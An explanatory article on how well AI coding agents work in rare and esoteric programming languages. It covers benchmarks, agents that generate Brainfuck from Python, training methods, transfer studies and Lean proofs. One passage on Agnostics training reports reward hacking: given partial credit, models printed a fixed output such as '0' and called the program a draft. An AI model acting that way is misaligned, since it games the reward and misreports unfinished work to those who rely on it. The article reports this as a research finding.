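The models failed differently from those that struggled with OCaml and Haskell. According to the *EsoLang-Bench* website, 83.9% of the errors in Brainfuck were programs that ran but gave the wrong output. Brainfuck's only possible syntax error is an unmatched bracket, so almost any string of its symbols is a valid program, even if it does nothing useful. The high share of wrong outputs therefore doesn't mean that models know Brainfuck's rules better than Haskell's.

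Adding three solved examples to the prompt made almost no difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but their table implies a gain of only 0.25 points. Across all the models and languages, 26 of 2,000 attempts succeeded without examples and 31 of 2,000 succeeded with them.

It is also unclear what the examples contained. According to the main text, they did not reveal solutions to the test problems, but an appendix lists test problems among them, including the sum of two integers in Brainfuck. If the appendix is right, a model could have solved three problems in each language by copying, yet models solved fewer than three in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language.

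Examples seem to help more when the new language resembles one the model already knows. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) covers four other languages, including Pyth, which is derived from Python. Examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, and Sharma and Chopra attribute this to the models' knowledge of Python.

### What changed between March and May

Sharma and Chopra published the first version of their paper in March 2026 and had revised it by May, making the conclusions more careful. The *EsoLang-Bench* website, which presents the March results, says that code generation "relies on training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". It compares 3.8% in the esoteric languages with about 90% on "equivalent Python tasks". The 90% figure seems to come from standard benchmarks with different problems.

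For the revised version, Sharma and Chopra ran the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, which made the comparison much fairer and the gap larger. But they now describe the benchmark as a measure of how well models generalise to unfamiliar languages, and acknowledge that they can't see what the models were trained on. In March they estimated that training data for these languages was 5,000 to 100,000 times scarcer than for Python. In May they relied on a count of GitHub repositories, which gave a range of about 340 to 60,000 times.

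The revision also makes it uncertain which models took the test. The March version has scores for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The May version replaces them with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but all 75 scores are unchanged. Three new models would be extremely unlikely to match their predecessors on every score, so one of the versions probably names the wrong models. The two and five Brainfuck problems credited to GPT-5.4 may therefore have been solved by GPT-5.2.

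The two versions also describe the prompts differently. The March version includes a template that shows the model the tests before its first attempt, while according to the May version, the first prompt contained only the problem's description. These discrepancies cast little doubt on the basic finding that models did very badly in these languages when they had to write the program in a single answer, but they make small differences between the scores hard to interpret.

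### What agents could do by June

In March, Sharma and Chopra had also tried two agents on Brainfuck. Codex solved 11 of the 80 problems and Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, solved 10. Most of the failures on easy problems involved reading or printing whole numbers. In ten attempts at adding two numbers, Codex first printed a semicolon instead of 12, and later printed fixed answers and repeated its input. Sharma and Chopra concluded that if a technique such as reading or printing whole numbers is absent from the training data, "no amount of iteration or retrieval can synthesize it from first principles".

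Their follow-up with Sushrut Thorat, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, is strong evidence against that. The three researchers tested six agents in every language except Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run its programs as often as it liked, but it had only three submissions per problem and never saw the six tests.

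| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

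When Gonzalez published her post, at least two available agents, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, could already work in languages far rarer than Haskell, but only on small problems. The weaker agents fit her description much better. Haiku 4.5 solved only four of the 80 problems in Brainfuck and four in Befunge-98, even though a beginner could solve nearly all 80 in Python.

The results were also consistent. The researchers ran each agent in three separate sessions per language, and the number of problems it solved never varied by more than two. GPT-5.4 solved 79, 78 and 79 of the Brainfuck problems, and Opus 4.6 solved 64, 63 and 64. If Opus had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its totals would typically vary by three or four. The smaller variation suggests that it could solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never, although the totals alone don't prove that it solved the same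 ones each time.

Changing the harness made little difference to the two strongest agents. When the researchers repeated the Brainfuck and Befunge-98 tests in another harness, OpenCode, each agent solved only one or two fewer problems per language.

### From two problems to 79

GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score rose enormously as the researchers gave it more freedom:

| How GPT-5.4 worked | Problems solved | What it learned from a failed attempt |
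|---|---|---|
| One answer | 2 of 80 | Nothing |
| Up to five rounds of corrections | 5 of 80 | The tests, its output on each, and any error messages |
| As an agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 of 80 | How many hidden tests it had passed |
| As an agent, free to write programs that generate Brainfuck | 79 of 80 | How many hidden tests it had passed |

The jump from five problems to 29 has several possible causes. An agent can break a problem into parts, keep notes and reuse earlier programs, whereas the model in the first two tests started each problem from scratch. The instructions also differed. The original description of Brainfuck warned about unmatched brackets and endless loops. The agents' version also warned that numbers arrive as characters, and said to print them by repeatedly dividing by 10, the technique that Codex had lacked in March. The agents were at a disadvantage in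 one respect, because they could not see the inputs and expected outputs they had to match, as the model could in the second test. And if the earlier scores belong to GPT-5.2, some of the improvement comes from a better model.

The last step, from 29 to 79, is a fairer comparison because the model, problems and scoring were the same. But the researchers took away GPT-5.4's shell, the tool for running commands, to stop it from using another language to generate Brainfuck. The benchmark's command for trying out programs normally runs in the shell, so testing may also have become harder. Opus 4.6 fell too, from 64 problems to 27. Losing the generator is probably the main reason, since Brainfuck is laborious to write by hand, but it may not explain the whole drop.

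### How agents generated Brainfuck from Python

Writing a program that produces another program is called metaprogramming. A simplified version of what the agents wrote looks like this:

```python
code, pointer = "", 0

def go(cell):
    global code, pointer
    code += ">" * (cell - pointer) + "<" * (pointer - cell)
    pointer = cell

def add_into(source, target):
    global code
    go(source); code += "[-"
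    go(target); code += "+"
    go(source); code += "]"
```

If the pointer is at cell 0, `add_into(1, 0)` produces `>[-<+>]`, which is nearly the same as the loop in the addition program above. `add_into(1, 40)` produces the same loop with 39 arrows in each direction, and Python counts them. An agent can use small functions like this one to build larger ones that read a number, compare two numbers or print a result. It only needs to get each function right once.

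Nobody told the agents to use Python to generate their programs. In one session, Opus 4.6 wrote the first three Brainfuck programs by hand. Its handwritten program for adding two integers was 1,884 characters and failed. It then wrote a Python library that stored each decimal digit in its own cell and the sign in another. The library generated a 24,500-character program that passed every test, and Opus reused the library for later problems.

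Opus also adapted its algorithms to the language. One problem asks whether a word is a rotation of another, as "deabc" is of "abcde". The usual method is to join the first word to a copy of itself and look for the second word inside the result. Opus considered this but decided that searching inside a string was too hard in Brainfuck, so it tried each possible rotation instead. This suggests that it did more than translate a memorised Python solution line by line.

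The agents didn't depend on Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems when it had to write its generator in JavaScript and 79 in Rust. Opus solved 63 in JavaScript, about as many as in Python, but only 55 in Rust.

### Advice compared with working code

If stronger agents succeed because they have a better strategy, weaker agents might succeed once that strategy is explained to them. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* reports a test of this. The researchers wrote up Opus's methods as detailed advice, which included generating Brainfuck from Python, storing numbers as decimal digits and testing with negative numbers. In another condition, they added a small library of helper code taken from the strong agents' sessions. The library contained no solutions to the problems.

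| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice did very little, but with the helper code, Sonnet solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus had without help, and GPT-5.4 mini came fairly close. Both could evidently solve most of the problems once they had reliable functions for handling numbers, but they couldn't build those functions themselves, even with instructions. Haiku failed with either kind of help. The researchers found that weaker agents usually accepted the advice but carried it out badly. For example, they might write a generator that produced faulty code and then try to patch its output by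 hand.

This explanation fits Brainfuck better than Befunge-98. The Befunge-98 library contained a simulator for running programs but no code for generating them, and the agents could already run Befunge-98 programs as often as they liked. It isn't obvious why adding the simulator should have raised the number of problems GPT-5.4 mini solved from 15 to 64. Perhaps the agent could learn exactly what each command does from the simulator's short Python code, or could more easily run many tests at once.

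More test runs helped some agents more than others. The agents were allowed between three and 30 test runs per problem, or an unlimited number. As the limit rose, Opus improved in both languages, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku hardly improved at all. Opus also solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with roughly half as many tokens as Sonnet used, so success did not come from simply writing more.

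These results complicate the claim that agents fail in rare languages because they lack information or tools. All six agents had the same summary of each language and could run their programs without limit, yet their averages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. The documentation and feedback were enough for the best agents, but the others could not make good use of them.

### Unfamiliar or just difficult

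People find Brainfuck extremely hard to use, however much they have read about it, so a model's failure in it may be due more to the language's difficulty than to poor generalisation.

In the May version, Sharma and Chopra answer the related objection that the tasks are too hard for current models. They point out that AI systems have won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and discovered new algorithms, and that models do well in Rust, which has less public code than Python. They conclude that difficulty alone doesn't explain single-digit scores, and that the likely cause is a lack of training on these languages.

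The comparison with Rust is evidence that the problems aren't too hard, but the models' perfect scores in Python had already ruled that out. Rust is both much more common than Brainfuck and much easier to write, so the comparison can't show whether models do worse in Brainfuck because they have seen less of it or because it is harder to write. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and Chopra say that the exotic syntax matters more than the shortage of training data. They accept that proving the cause would take an experiment, such as inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training.

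The agents' scores provide a rough check. If scarcity were the main obstacle, agents should do best in the esoteric language with the most public code. They did worst in it:

| Language | GitHub repositories with its tag, May 2026 | Average score of the six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 35.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 83.5% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 47.5% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 48.1% |

Four languages are too few to establish a pattern, and all of them are very rare compared with Python, which has about 685,000 tagged repositories. The design of the languages probably explains why Whitespace was so much easier than Brainfuck, since the amount of public code evidently can't explain the difference. Whitespace looks strange, but it is a fairly ordinary language, with a single command each for multiplying, dividing, reading a whole number, and printing one.

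Whitespace also shows that a single-shot test can be misleading. None of the five models in the original study solved a Whitespace problem, and Sharma and Chopra blamed a lack of training data. They showed that models could reproduce a correct Whitespace program when given one, but kept adding visible text, such as an introduction in English, when asked to write a new one. An agent can avoid this by writing a short script that converts readable instructions into spaces and tabs. Opus wrote one before starting the first problem and solved all 80. The earlier models may have understood the language better than their scores suggested, and failed mostly because they couldn't write new programs without adding visible text.

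### Does generating code from Python count as generalising?

A sceptic could say that GPT-5.4 never learned to program in Brainfuck. It turned each problem into a Python problem, which it was already good at, and used a program to generate the Brainfuck code. Without the generator, it fails almost two-thirds of the problems. It may not have come up with the idea of a generator either, because hobbyists have published compilers that turn ordinary code into Brainfuck, and its training data may include some of them.

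But the agent had to write the generator itself, which required understanding Brainfuck. Each of the generator's functions has to produce the right symbols, leave the pointer in a known place and avoid overwriting cells still in use. Human programmers also avoid writing machine code by hand, and this doesn't show that they can't apply what they know to a new computer.

Gonzalez's claim is about agents with tools, so the sceptic's distinction matters less than it may seem. GPT-5.4 applied concepts from Python to Brainfuck and solved 79 of 80 problems. If it can do this whenever Python is available, which is nearly always, it has a real ability to work in unfamiliar languages.

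Metaprogramming is a narrower ability than the score suggests, though. A generator helps most when a language has few rules but requires a lot of bookkeeping. Haskell handles the bookkeeping itself but requires the programmer to know its types and libraries. A Python program that generates Haskell would still need to produce correct types and function names, so an agent that doesn't know them would gain little from writing one. Metaprogramming therefore can't explain away failures in Haskell, and success with it in Brainfuck doesn't predict success in Haskell.

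The Shakespeare results are better evidence on this point. The researchers say that strong agents could write Shakespeare programs directly and did not rely mainly on generators. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems and Opus solved 70, although the language has only 11 tagged repositories. In the original study, no model solved more than two problems in Shakespeare.

Some of that improvement may come from better instructions. One of the original study's sample programs sets a character's value to 72 with "You are 72", but according to the agents' instructions, this is invalid and agents must build numbers from nouns and adjectives. If the models in the original study saw such examples, they could have learned the wrong rules. Better instructions wouldn't diminish the strongest agents' achievement, since they still had to follow unfamiliar rules through 80 different programs.

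### Whether mainstream scores predict these results

The researchers also compared the agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of repairs to real Python projects:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Esoteric average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
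| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |

The six agents score within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but 88 points separate the best and worst in the esoteric languages. The squared differences between the two rankings add up to 14, which gives a rank correlation of $1 - 84/210 = 0.6$, about the same as the correlation between Python and Rust scores in *Multi-LCB*. With only six agents, two unrelated rankings would match at least this well about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the rankings are related.

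Kimi K2.5 shows the most striking mismatch between scores. It is less than 3 points behind Opus on SWE-bench Verified, but solved only 36 of the 320 esoteric problems while Opus solved 278. However, an appendix names the model used in the esoteric tests as "kimi-k2-thinking", an earlier Kimi model. If that is correct, the two scores belong to different models, and Kimi K2.5 might have done better on the esoteric problems. Sonnet 4.6, a safer example, almost matches Opus on SWE-bench Verified but solved 12 Brainfuck problems to Opus's 64.

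Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, predicts the esoteric ranking better than LiveCodeBench's contest problems do. Its rank correlation with the esoteric average is 0.89, compared with 0.6 for LiveCodeBench. This makes some sense, because Terminal-Bench tasks also require an agent to try commands, study the results and build what it needs. General skill as an agent may therefore carry over to unfamiliar languages better than skill in Python does, though six agents are too few to be sure.

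### New languages made for ordinary work

Many companies have their own small languages, configuration formats and tools that hardly appear in public code. The three researchers see esoteric languages such as Brainfuck, which few people need to use, as a stand-in for these. New public languages pose the same problem. MoonBit, for example, is meant for practical use, but Giagnorio and colleagues class it as a no-resource language.

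Practical languages that an agent has hardly seen should be easier for it than Brainfuck because they were designed to be convenient, but they also have much more to learn. The complete rules of Brainfuck fit on a page, and those of Shakespeare, another esoteric language, take up only a few. A practical language may have hundreds of library functions with their own conventions, and an agent has to find the right one in the documentation. This is a large part of programming in Haskell, and no esoteric language tests it.

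The size of the task also matters. A single short Python function could solve each of the 80 problems. Acher and Jézéquel's chess programs in Icon and Lean are better evidence for larger projects, though a person reported errors to those agents.

Newer models have almost no room to improve on GPT-5.4's results on these problems. Sharma and Chopra planned to refresh the benchmark every six months from November 2026, with at least 40 new private problems each time and sometimes another language. New problems of the same difficulty would help rule out memorised solutions, but an agent that already has a good Brainfuck library would probably solve most of them too. Longer programs, or a newly invented language with a large library of its own, would better test how far this ability extends.

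## What kind of training makes skill carry over

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models got much better at rare languages without seeing any new human-written code in them. This suggests that agents don't write worse Haskell than Python only because there is less public Haskell. If that were the only cause, the gap should be very hard to close, since nobody can quickly write another 190 GB of Haskell. Whether improvement in one language spreads to others depends heavily on how developers train the model.

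### Training directly on a rare language

Agnostics trains a model by rewarding programs that print the right output. A language model first removes Python from problems that are written for it. For example, it rewrites a request for a Python function that identifies non-prime numbers as a request for a program that reads a number and prints "True" or "False". Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues converted 776 of 974 short exercises this way in under an hour. For most of their training, they used 5,369 harder Codeforces contest problems, which already specify inputs and outputs.

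The second step is to write a short configuration file for each language. Lua's file has four lines, which give the version, the install command, a file name and the run command. OCaml and Fortran took about an hour each to set up.

Training then scores each of the model's 32 programs for a problem against the whole group. Because a program either passes or fails, the scores depend only on $p$, the share of the group that passes:

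$$\hat{A}_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If 16 of the 32 programs pass, each passing program scores +1 and each failing one −1. If only one passes, it scores about +5.6 and the others −0.18 each. A rare success therefore has a large effect, which helps explain how a model could start learning Fortran from a success rate of 0.09%. At that rate, only about 3% of groups would contain a passing program if all the problems were equally hard, and the model earned no reward for the first several steps. Over one pass through the problems, it wrote 11,400 correct programs, compared with 158 for the untrained model in the same number of attempts.

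Partial credit made things worse. When the researchers gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran but printed the wrong answer, models learned to ignore the problem and print the same output every time, such as "0", often describing the program as a draft.

The table shows pass@1 on 499 LiveCodeBench problems for two small Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each score after training comes from a separate copy of the model trained only in that language.

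| Language | Qwen 3 4B, before | Qwen 3 4B, after | Qwen 3 8B, before | Qwen 3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% | 9% | 25% |
| R | 10% | 15% | 9% | 19% |
| OCaml | 1% | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% | 0% | 17% |

The original 4B model solves 34% of these problems in Python. Training therefore closed about half of the gap to that score in Lua and Julia, slightly less in Fortran, and about a fifth in R and OCaml. In Fortran, the trained model overtook Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 6%, or 12% with extended thinking.

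This is strong evidence that the amount of public code in a language doesn't determine how well a model can write it. The training set contained problems and tests but no human-written Lua or Fortran, and Qwen's developers had probably already used nearly all the public code in these languages. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which further training on existing rare-language code made little difference.

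Training on synthetic examples from a stronger model worked much less well than training with rewards. A 4B model trained on about 2,000 Fortran solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 3%. Many of those solutions were probably wrong, since Sonnet itself solved so few of the test problems. But reward training did not improve two models smaller than 4B, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

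To see what the 4B model had learned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 classify the bugs in its OCaml programs. After training, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with faulty logic rose from 18% to 25%, probably because logic errors are hard to identify in a program full of syntax errors. These results fit the view that models mostly lack facts about rare languages. But the trained model still failed 93% of the time in OCaml, so it had much left to learn, including about algorithms.

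### Why practice in Lua didn't help with Julia

All of these gains come from direct training on the target language. The researchers also tested each trained model in languages it had not practised. The two Qwen models' scores fell in all 12 cases where a model trained in one of Lua, Julia and R was tested in another. After training in Lua, for example, the 4B model fell from 10% to about 7% in Julia and from 10% to 3% in R. These results contradict the researchers' conclusion that training in one language does not lower performance in others. An older model, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, improved in all six such cases, but by less than 4 points each time.

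Training in Lua hardly changed the 4B model's Python score, which went from 34% to 33%. If practising contest problems in Lua had taught the model better algorithms, its Python score should have improved too. It seems to have learned Lua itself and become slightly worse at similar languages.

In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly by using reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on Codeforces problems in one language, then testing it in Go, PHP or Ruby. Training in the test language raised the score steadily, while training in a different language, averaged over ten such languages, had little effect and sometimes lowered the score.

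This is some of the best support for Gonzalez's general complaint. The model got better at solving problems in one language, but the improvement mostly didn't carry over to another, and Go, PHP and Ruby all have far more public code than Haskell. However, the model is from 2024 and is small by current standards.

### Teaching the same program in several languages

Models transfer skills between human languages much better than between programming languages. Wu, Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the training data includes translations. They cite a finding that 0.34% of the training data for Google's PaLM model contained sentences alongside their translations, more than 30 million pairs in all. People also write about the same subjects in different human languages. Code has few such pairs. For example, a Python script for training a language model rarely has a counterpart in Ruby.

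So the researchers made the pairs themselves. They took contest problems with Python solutions, had a much larger model translate the solutions into other languages, and discarded every translation that failed the tests. Before any reinforcement learning, they put Llama through supervised fine-tuning (the "SFT" in the title), in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. They compared three versions of the code examples, each with about 142,000 programs for the same 3,111 problems:

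- All the programs were in one language, the one that the model would later practise with rewards.
- The programs were in eight languages, but each problem appeared in only one of them.
- The programs were in eight languages, and every problem appeared in all eight.

The second version is a control, because any improvement from the third could otherwise come just from seeing more languages. The researchers then trained each model with rewards in either C++ or Python, and tested it in Go, PHP and Ruby, which none of the three versions included.

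Skill carried over best in the models trained on every problem in all eight languages. Training on unrelated programs in those languages also helped in some cases, such as when the later practice was in C++, but matching the programs evidently had a further benefit.

When the practice was in Python and the test was in one of the other seven fine-tuning languages, the model trained on matching programs even beat models whose code training was entirely in the test language. That result reflects both transfer and direct training, because the model had already been trained on examples in the test language. The results for Go, PHP and Ruby are much closer to pure transfer, although Llama's pre-training included those languages.

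Wu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transfer isn't really needed for this kind of task. Agnostics shows that a developer can reuse the same contest problem to train a model in any language. They therefore added a second task, judging whether an existing program is correct, which requires training examples in a particular language. The results were similar. They did not test reasoning models or agents, so it isn't known how much today's strongest agents would gain.

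### Mixing languages from the start

Pre-training can also teach what languages have in common. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on pairs drawn from seven popular languages. They compared training on 64 billion tokens of one language twice with training on those tokens once plus 64 billion tokens of another language. They then measured each model's loss in the first language, which is how badly it predicts code it hasn't seen.

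Six of the seven languages benefited from every partner. Java gained most from C#, which it closely resembles, and its loss fell by about 20%. Python improved slightly when mixed with Java but got slightly worse with each of the other five, although adding Python helped the other languages.

This is clear evidence of transfer, but it may not apply to Haskell. Assuming three or four characters per token, The Stack v2's training set contains a little over a billion tokens of Haskell, about one-fiftieth of what Yang and colleagues used for each language. They tested no low-resource language, and none as different from the others as Haskell is. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee that a model will write more working programs.

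They also tried placing each program next to its translation during pre-training, much as *Parallel-SFT* did later. Every pair included Python, but the models also got better at translating between other languages, such as Java and Go. The results for writing new programs were mixed. For the largest model in this comparison, the average pass rate across five languages rose from 32.5% to 33.8%, but Java accounted for all of the increase, rising from 14.6% to 32.3%. Python fell from 34.2% to 26.2% and C# from 37.3% to 32.9%. Pairing programs with their translations therefore doesn't help every language at every stage of training.

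### Whether models use the same concepts in every language

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it represents a loop in Python and a loop in Rust in the same way. A model processes text in a series of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) examined two models in five common languages and classed fewer than 0.7% of the neurons as specific to one language. Switching off one language's neurons sharply reduced the model's score in that language and had little effect on the others. The models' representations of programs that did the same thing in different languages were most similar in the middle layers.

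*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the concepts in the middle of two Llama-based models were close to English, and that neurons used for only one programming language tended to be near the output. The amount of sharing between programming languages varies by model. In *What, Where, and How* (2026), a DeepSeek model shared nearly twice as much between Python and Rust as a Qwen model did. The Qwen model did not treat Python's `def` and Rust's `fn` as equivalent, even though both define a function.

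The evidence linking similar representations to better transfer is correlational, and a model could represent two languages similarly without using those similarities to write code. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that training a model on matching programs made its representations of Go, PHP and Ruby programs more alike and improved transfer. They think the first change caused the second, but the training could have caused each separately.

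To test for a cause, researchers have to change the representation and see what the model writes. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, did this in several current open models. Each prompt asked for a certain function in a certain language and ended with the same closing words. After the model had read the prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the request, so it had to work from the internal state it had formed at the closing words. They proposed that this state, $Z$, is roughly a sum of separate parts:

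$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_{\text{function}} + Z_{\text{language}}$$

Here $Z_0$ is whatever all the prompts have in common. Subtracting one function's state from another's in the same language should cancel the language and leave only the change of function. The researchers calculated the change to a chosen function without any Haskell prompts, and the change to Haskell without any prompts for that function. When they added both changes to the state for a prompt that specified neither, the model wrote the chosen function in Haskell. Combinations like this worked most of the time in the newer models, but not in Pythia, an older model with little training on code.

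The separation isn't perfect. When Christensen and colleagues took the internal change that represents "use iteration" from Haskell prompts and applied it to a Java prompt, the model wrote valid Java, but in a more Haskell-like style than usual. They tested only four functions, all of which the models could already write, and chose models that were unusually good at working without the original request.

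In their last experiment, they tested transfer directly by inventing an algorithm called `vantril` and training models on it only in Python. The models could then write it in several other languages. Llama's failure to transfer in *Parallel-SFT* doesn't contradict this result, because the two experiments tested different things. The newer models had to learn one algorithm and express it in languages they already knew, while Llama had to become a better problem solver in general, which is harder to measure and perhaps harder to transfer.

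Shared concepts can explain how an agent can use an algorithm in Haskell after learning it in Python. They don't guarantee that its Haskell code will compile, so this research can't show that an agent will be reliable in a given language.

### Lean, a rare language in which AI does well

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its type checking is even stricter than Haskell's, and a proof that skips a step won't compile. If scarce public code were the main obstacle, agents should be poor at Lean, which has little of it.

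In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. People had expected the proof to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human effort to write one, congratulated the company in *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog.

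The proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, so Mathlib has fewer than 2.6 million lines. At about 50 characters a line, that is roughly 0.13 GB, or 3% of the Haskell in The Stack v2's training set. Lean is a low-resource language even counting other public code, but less so now that Anthropic has published the proof. An agent can evidently multiply the public code in a rare language within two weeks, though most of this code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

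Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that the agents built on Mathlib, adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, and followed a published mathematical argument. But people wrote no Lean for the project beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, and gave only occasional advice about priorities.

The harness mattered a great deal to the agents' success. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which and lets agents search for earlier results. They also used about six billion output tokens. The finished proof shows that agents can succeed in Lean with enough attempts and a reliable checker, but it doesn't show how often a single attempt works.

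Smaller projects suggest that Lean is becoming routine. Anthropic's researchers used three ordinary Claude subscriptions to produce a Lean proof of Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In September, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, said that people no longer need to write Lean themselves, just as they no longer need to write Python.

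These results rule out the simplest version of the scarcity explanation, in which agents can only be good at languages with a lot of public code. They don't show that skill in Python or mathematics carried over to Lean, because Anthropic describes the model as general-purpose but does not say how much Lean it practised in training. Lean is well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since its checker can verify any proof of a correctly stated theorem without a separate set of tests. Haskell's compiler can't verify that an ordinary program is correct. If Claude practised Lean extensively, its success comes mostly from direct training, and a company that wanted an agent to be better at Haskell would first have to write good Haskell tasks and tests.

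## What a failure in one language does and does not show about reliability

Gonzalez argues that an agent that generalises reliably would have succeeded in Haskell under the same conditions, so an agent that fails there doesn't generalise reliably. The argument is logically valid. Her critics mostly accept that agents fail, but deny that a reliable generaliser would have succeeded.

An agent that generalises well can still fail in one language, for two reasons. First, it can't work out from general skill alone that Haskell's function for updating a table is called `insertWith`, so without documentation even a perfect generaliser could fail. Second, some languages are harder for everyone, so a perfect generaliser would probably still make more mistakes in Brainfuck than in Python.

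A model that generalises reliably should usually succeed if it has a manual, a compiler and plenty of time, but it may fail if it has to answer at once from memory. Lang and colleagues tested GPT-5 without reasoning or a compiler, so their results are good evidence of a gap between its performance in Haskell and Java but weak evidence about how well it generalises.

The word "reliably" also makes the argument a matter of probability, because even a reliable agent sometimes fails.

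### How much a failure supports each explanation

A failure favours one explanation over its rivals only if the rivals made that failure less likely. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. The probability of an explanation $E$ after a failure is

$$P(E \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid E)\,P(E)}{\sum_i P(\text{failure} \mid E_i)\,P(E_i)}$$

All the probabilities in the next two tables are made up to show how the reasoning works, and are not estimates for any real agent. Suppose an agent fails a task in Haskell, and that four descriptions of it seemed equally likely beforehand:

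| Description of the agent | Chance of failing | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalises reliably and knows Haskell well | 5% | 25% | 2.7% |
| Generalises reliably but lacks facts about Haskell | 60% | 25% | 32.4% |
| Doesn't carry over its skill from other languages | 60% | 25% | 32.4% |
| Is weak at this task in every language | 60% | 25% | 32.4% |

The failure is strong evidence that something is wrong with the agent's Haskell, but it doesn't show what the problem is. Gonzalez's conclusion is right only if the third description is correct, and the failure leaves that description just as likely as the other two.

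To separate them, someone has to look at what went wrong. Here are some made-up chances of finding each fault in a failed program:

| Fault in the Haskell program | Lacks facts | Doesn't carry over skill | Weak in every language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown library name | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Broken grammar or type rule | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Wrong algorithm | 10% | 50% | 70% |

If these three explanations start out equally likely, an unknown library name raises the probability of missing facts from 33% to 63%. After a broken rule, missing facts (44%) are only slightly more likely than skill that doesn't carry over (39%). Missing facts would be a less likely explanation for a broken rule if the agent had a manual open.

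If the algorithm is wrong, missing facts are an unlikely explanation (8%), but general weakness (54%) is still more likely than Gonzalez's explanation (38%). With these numbers, no fault in the Haskell program can make her explanation the most likely one.

A Python run can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the same agent gets the algorithm right in Python, and that the chance of this was 90% if it only has trouble with Haskell but 20% if it is weak in every language. Combined with the wrong algorithm in Haskell, this result raises the probability of Gonzalez's explanation, that the agent only has trouble with Haskell, to 66%. That figure depends on the assumed numbers, and a real agent may have several of these problems at once.

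### Why success in Haskell would prove less

If Claude Code had built a working Symphony in Haskell, that would have been evidence against the claim that agents do badly in Haskell. It could not have shown that agents generalise beyond their training data, because that data includes Haskell, and the agent might have succeeded by combining pieces of code it had seen before.

Testing in a rarer language helps, but researchers seldom know how rare it was in training. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compares ordinary tasks with altered versions, such as programs in a language whose list indices start at 1 instead of 0. It warns that nobody can be certain how rarely the altered conditions appeared in a model's training. If they appeared often, the model's score would overstate how well it handles new conditions.

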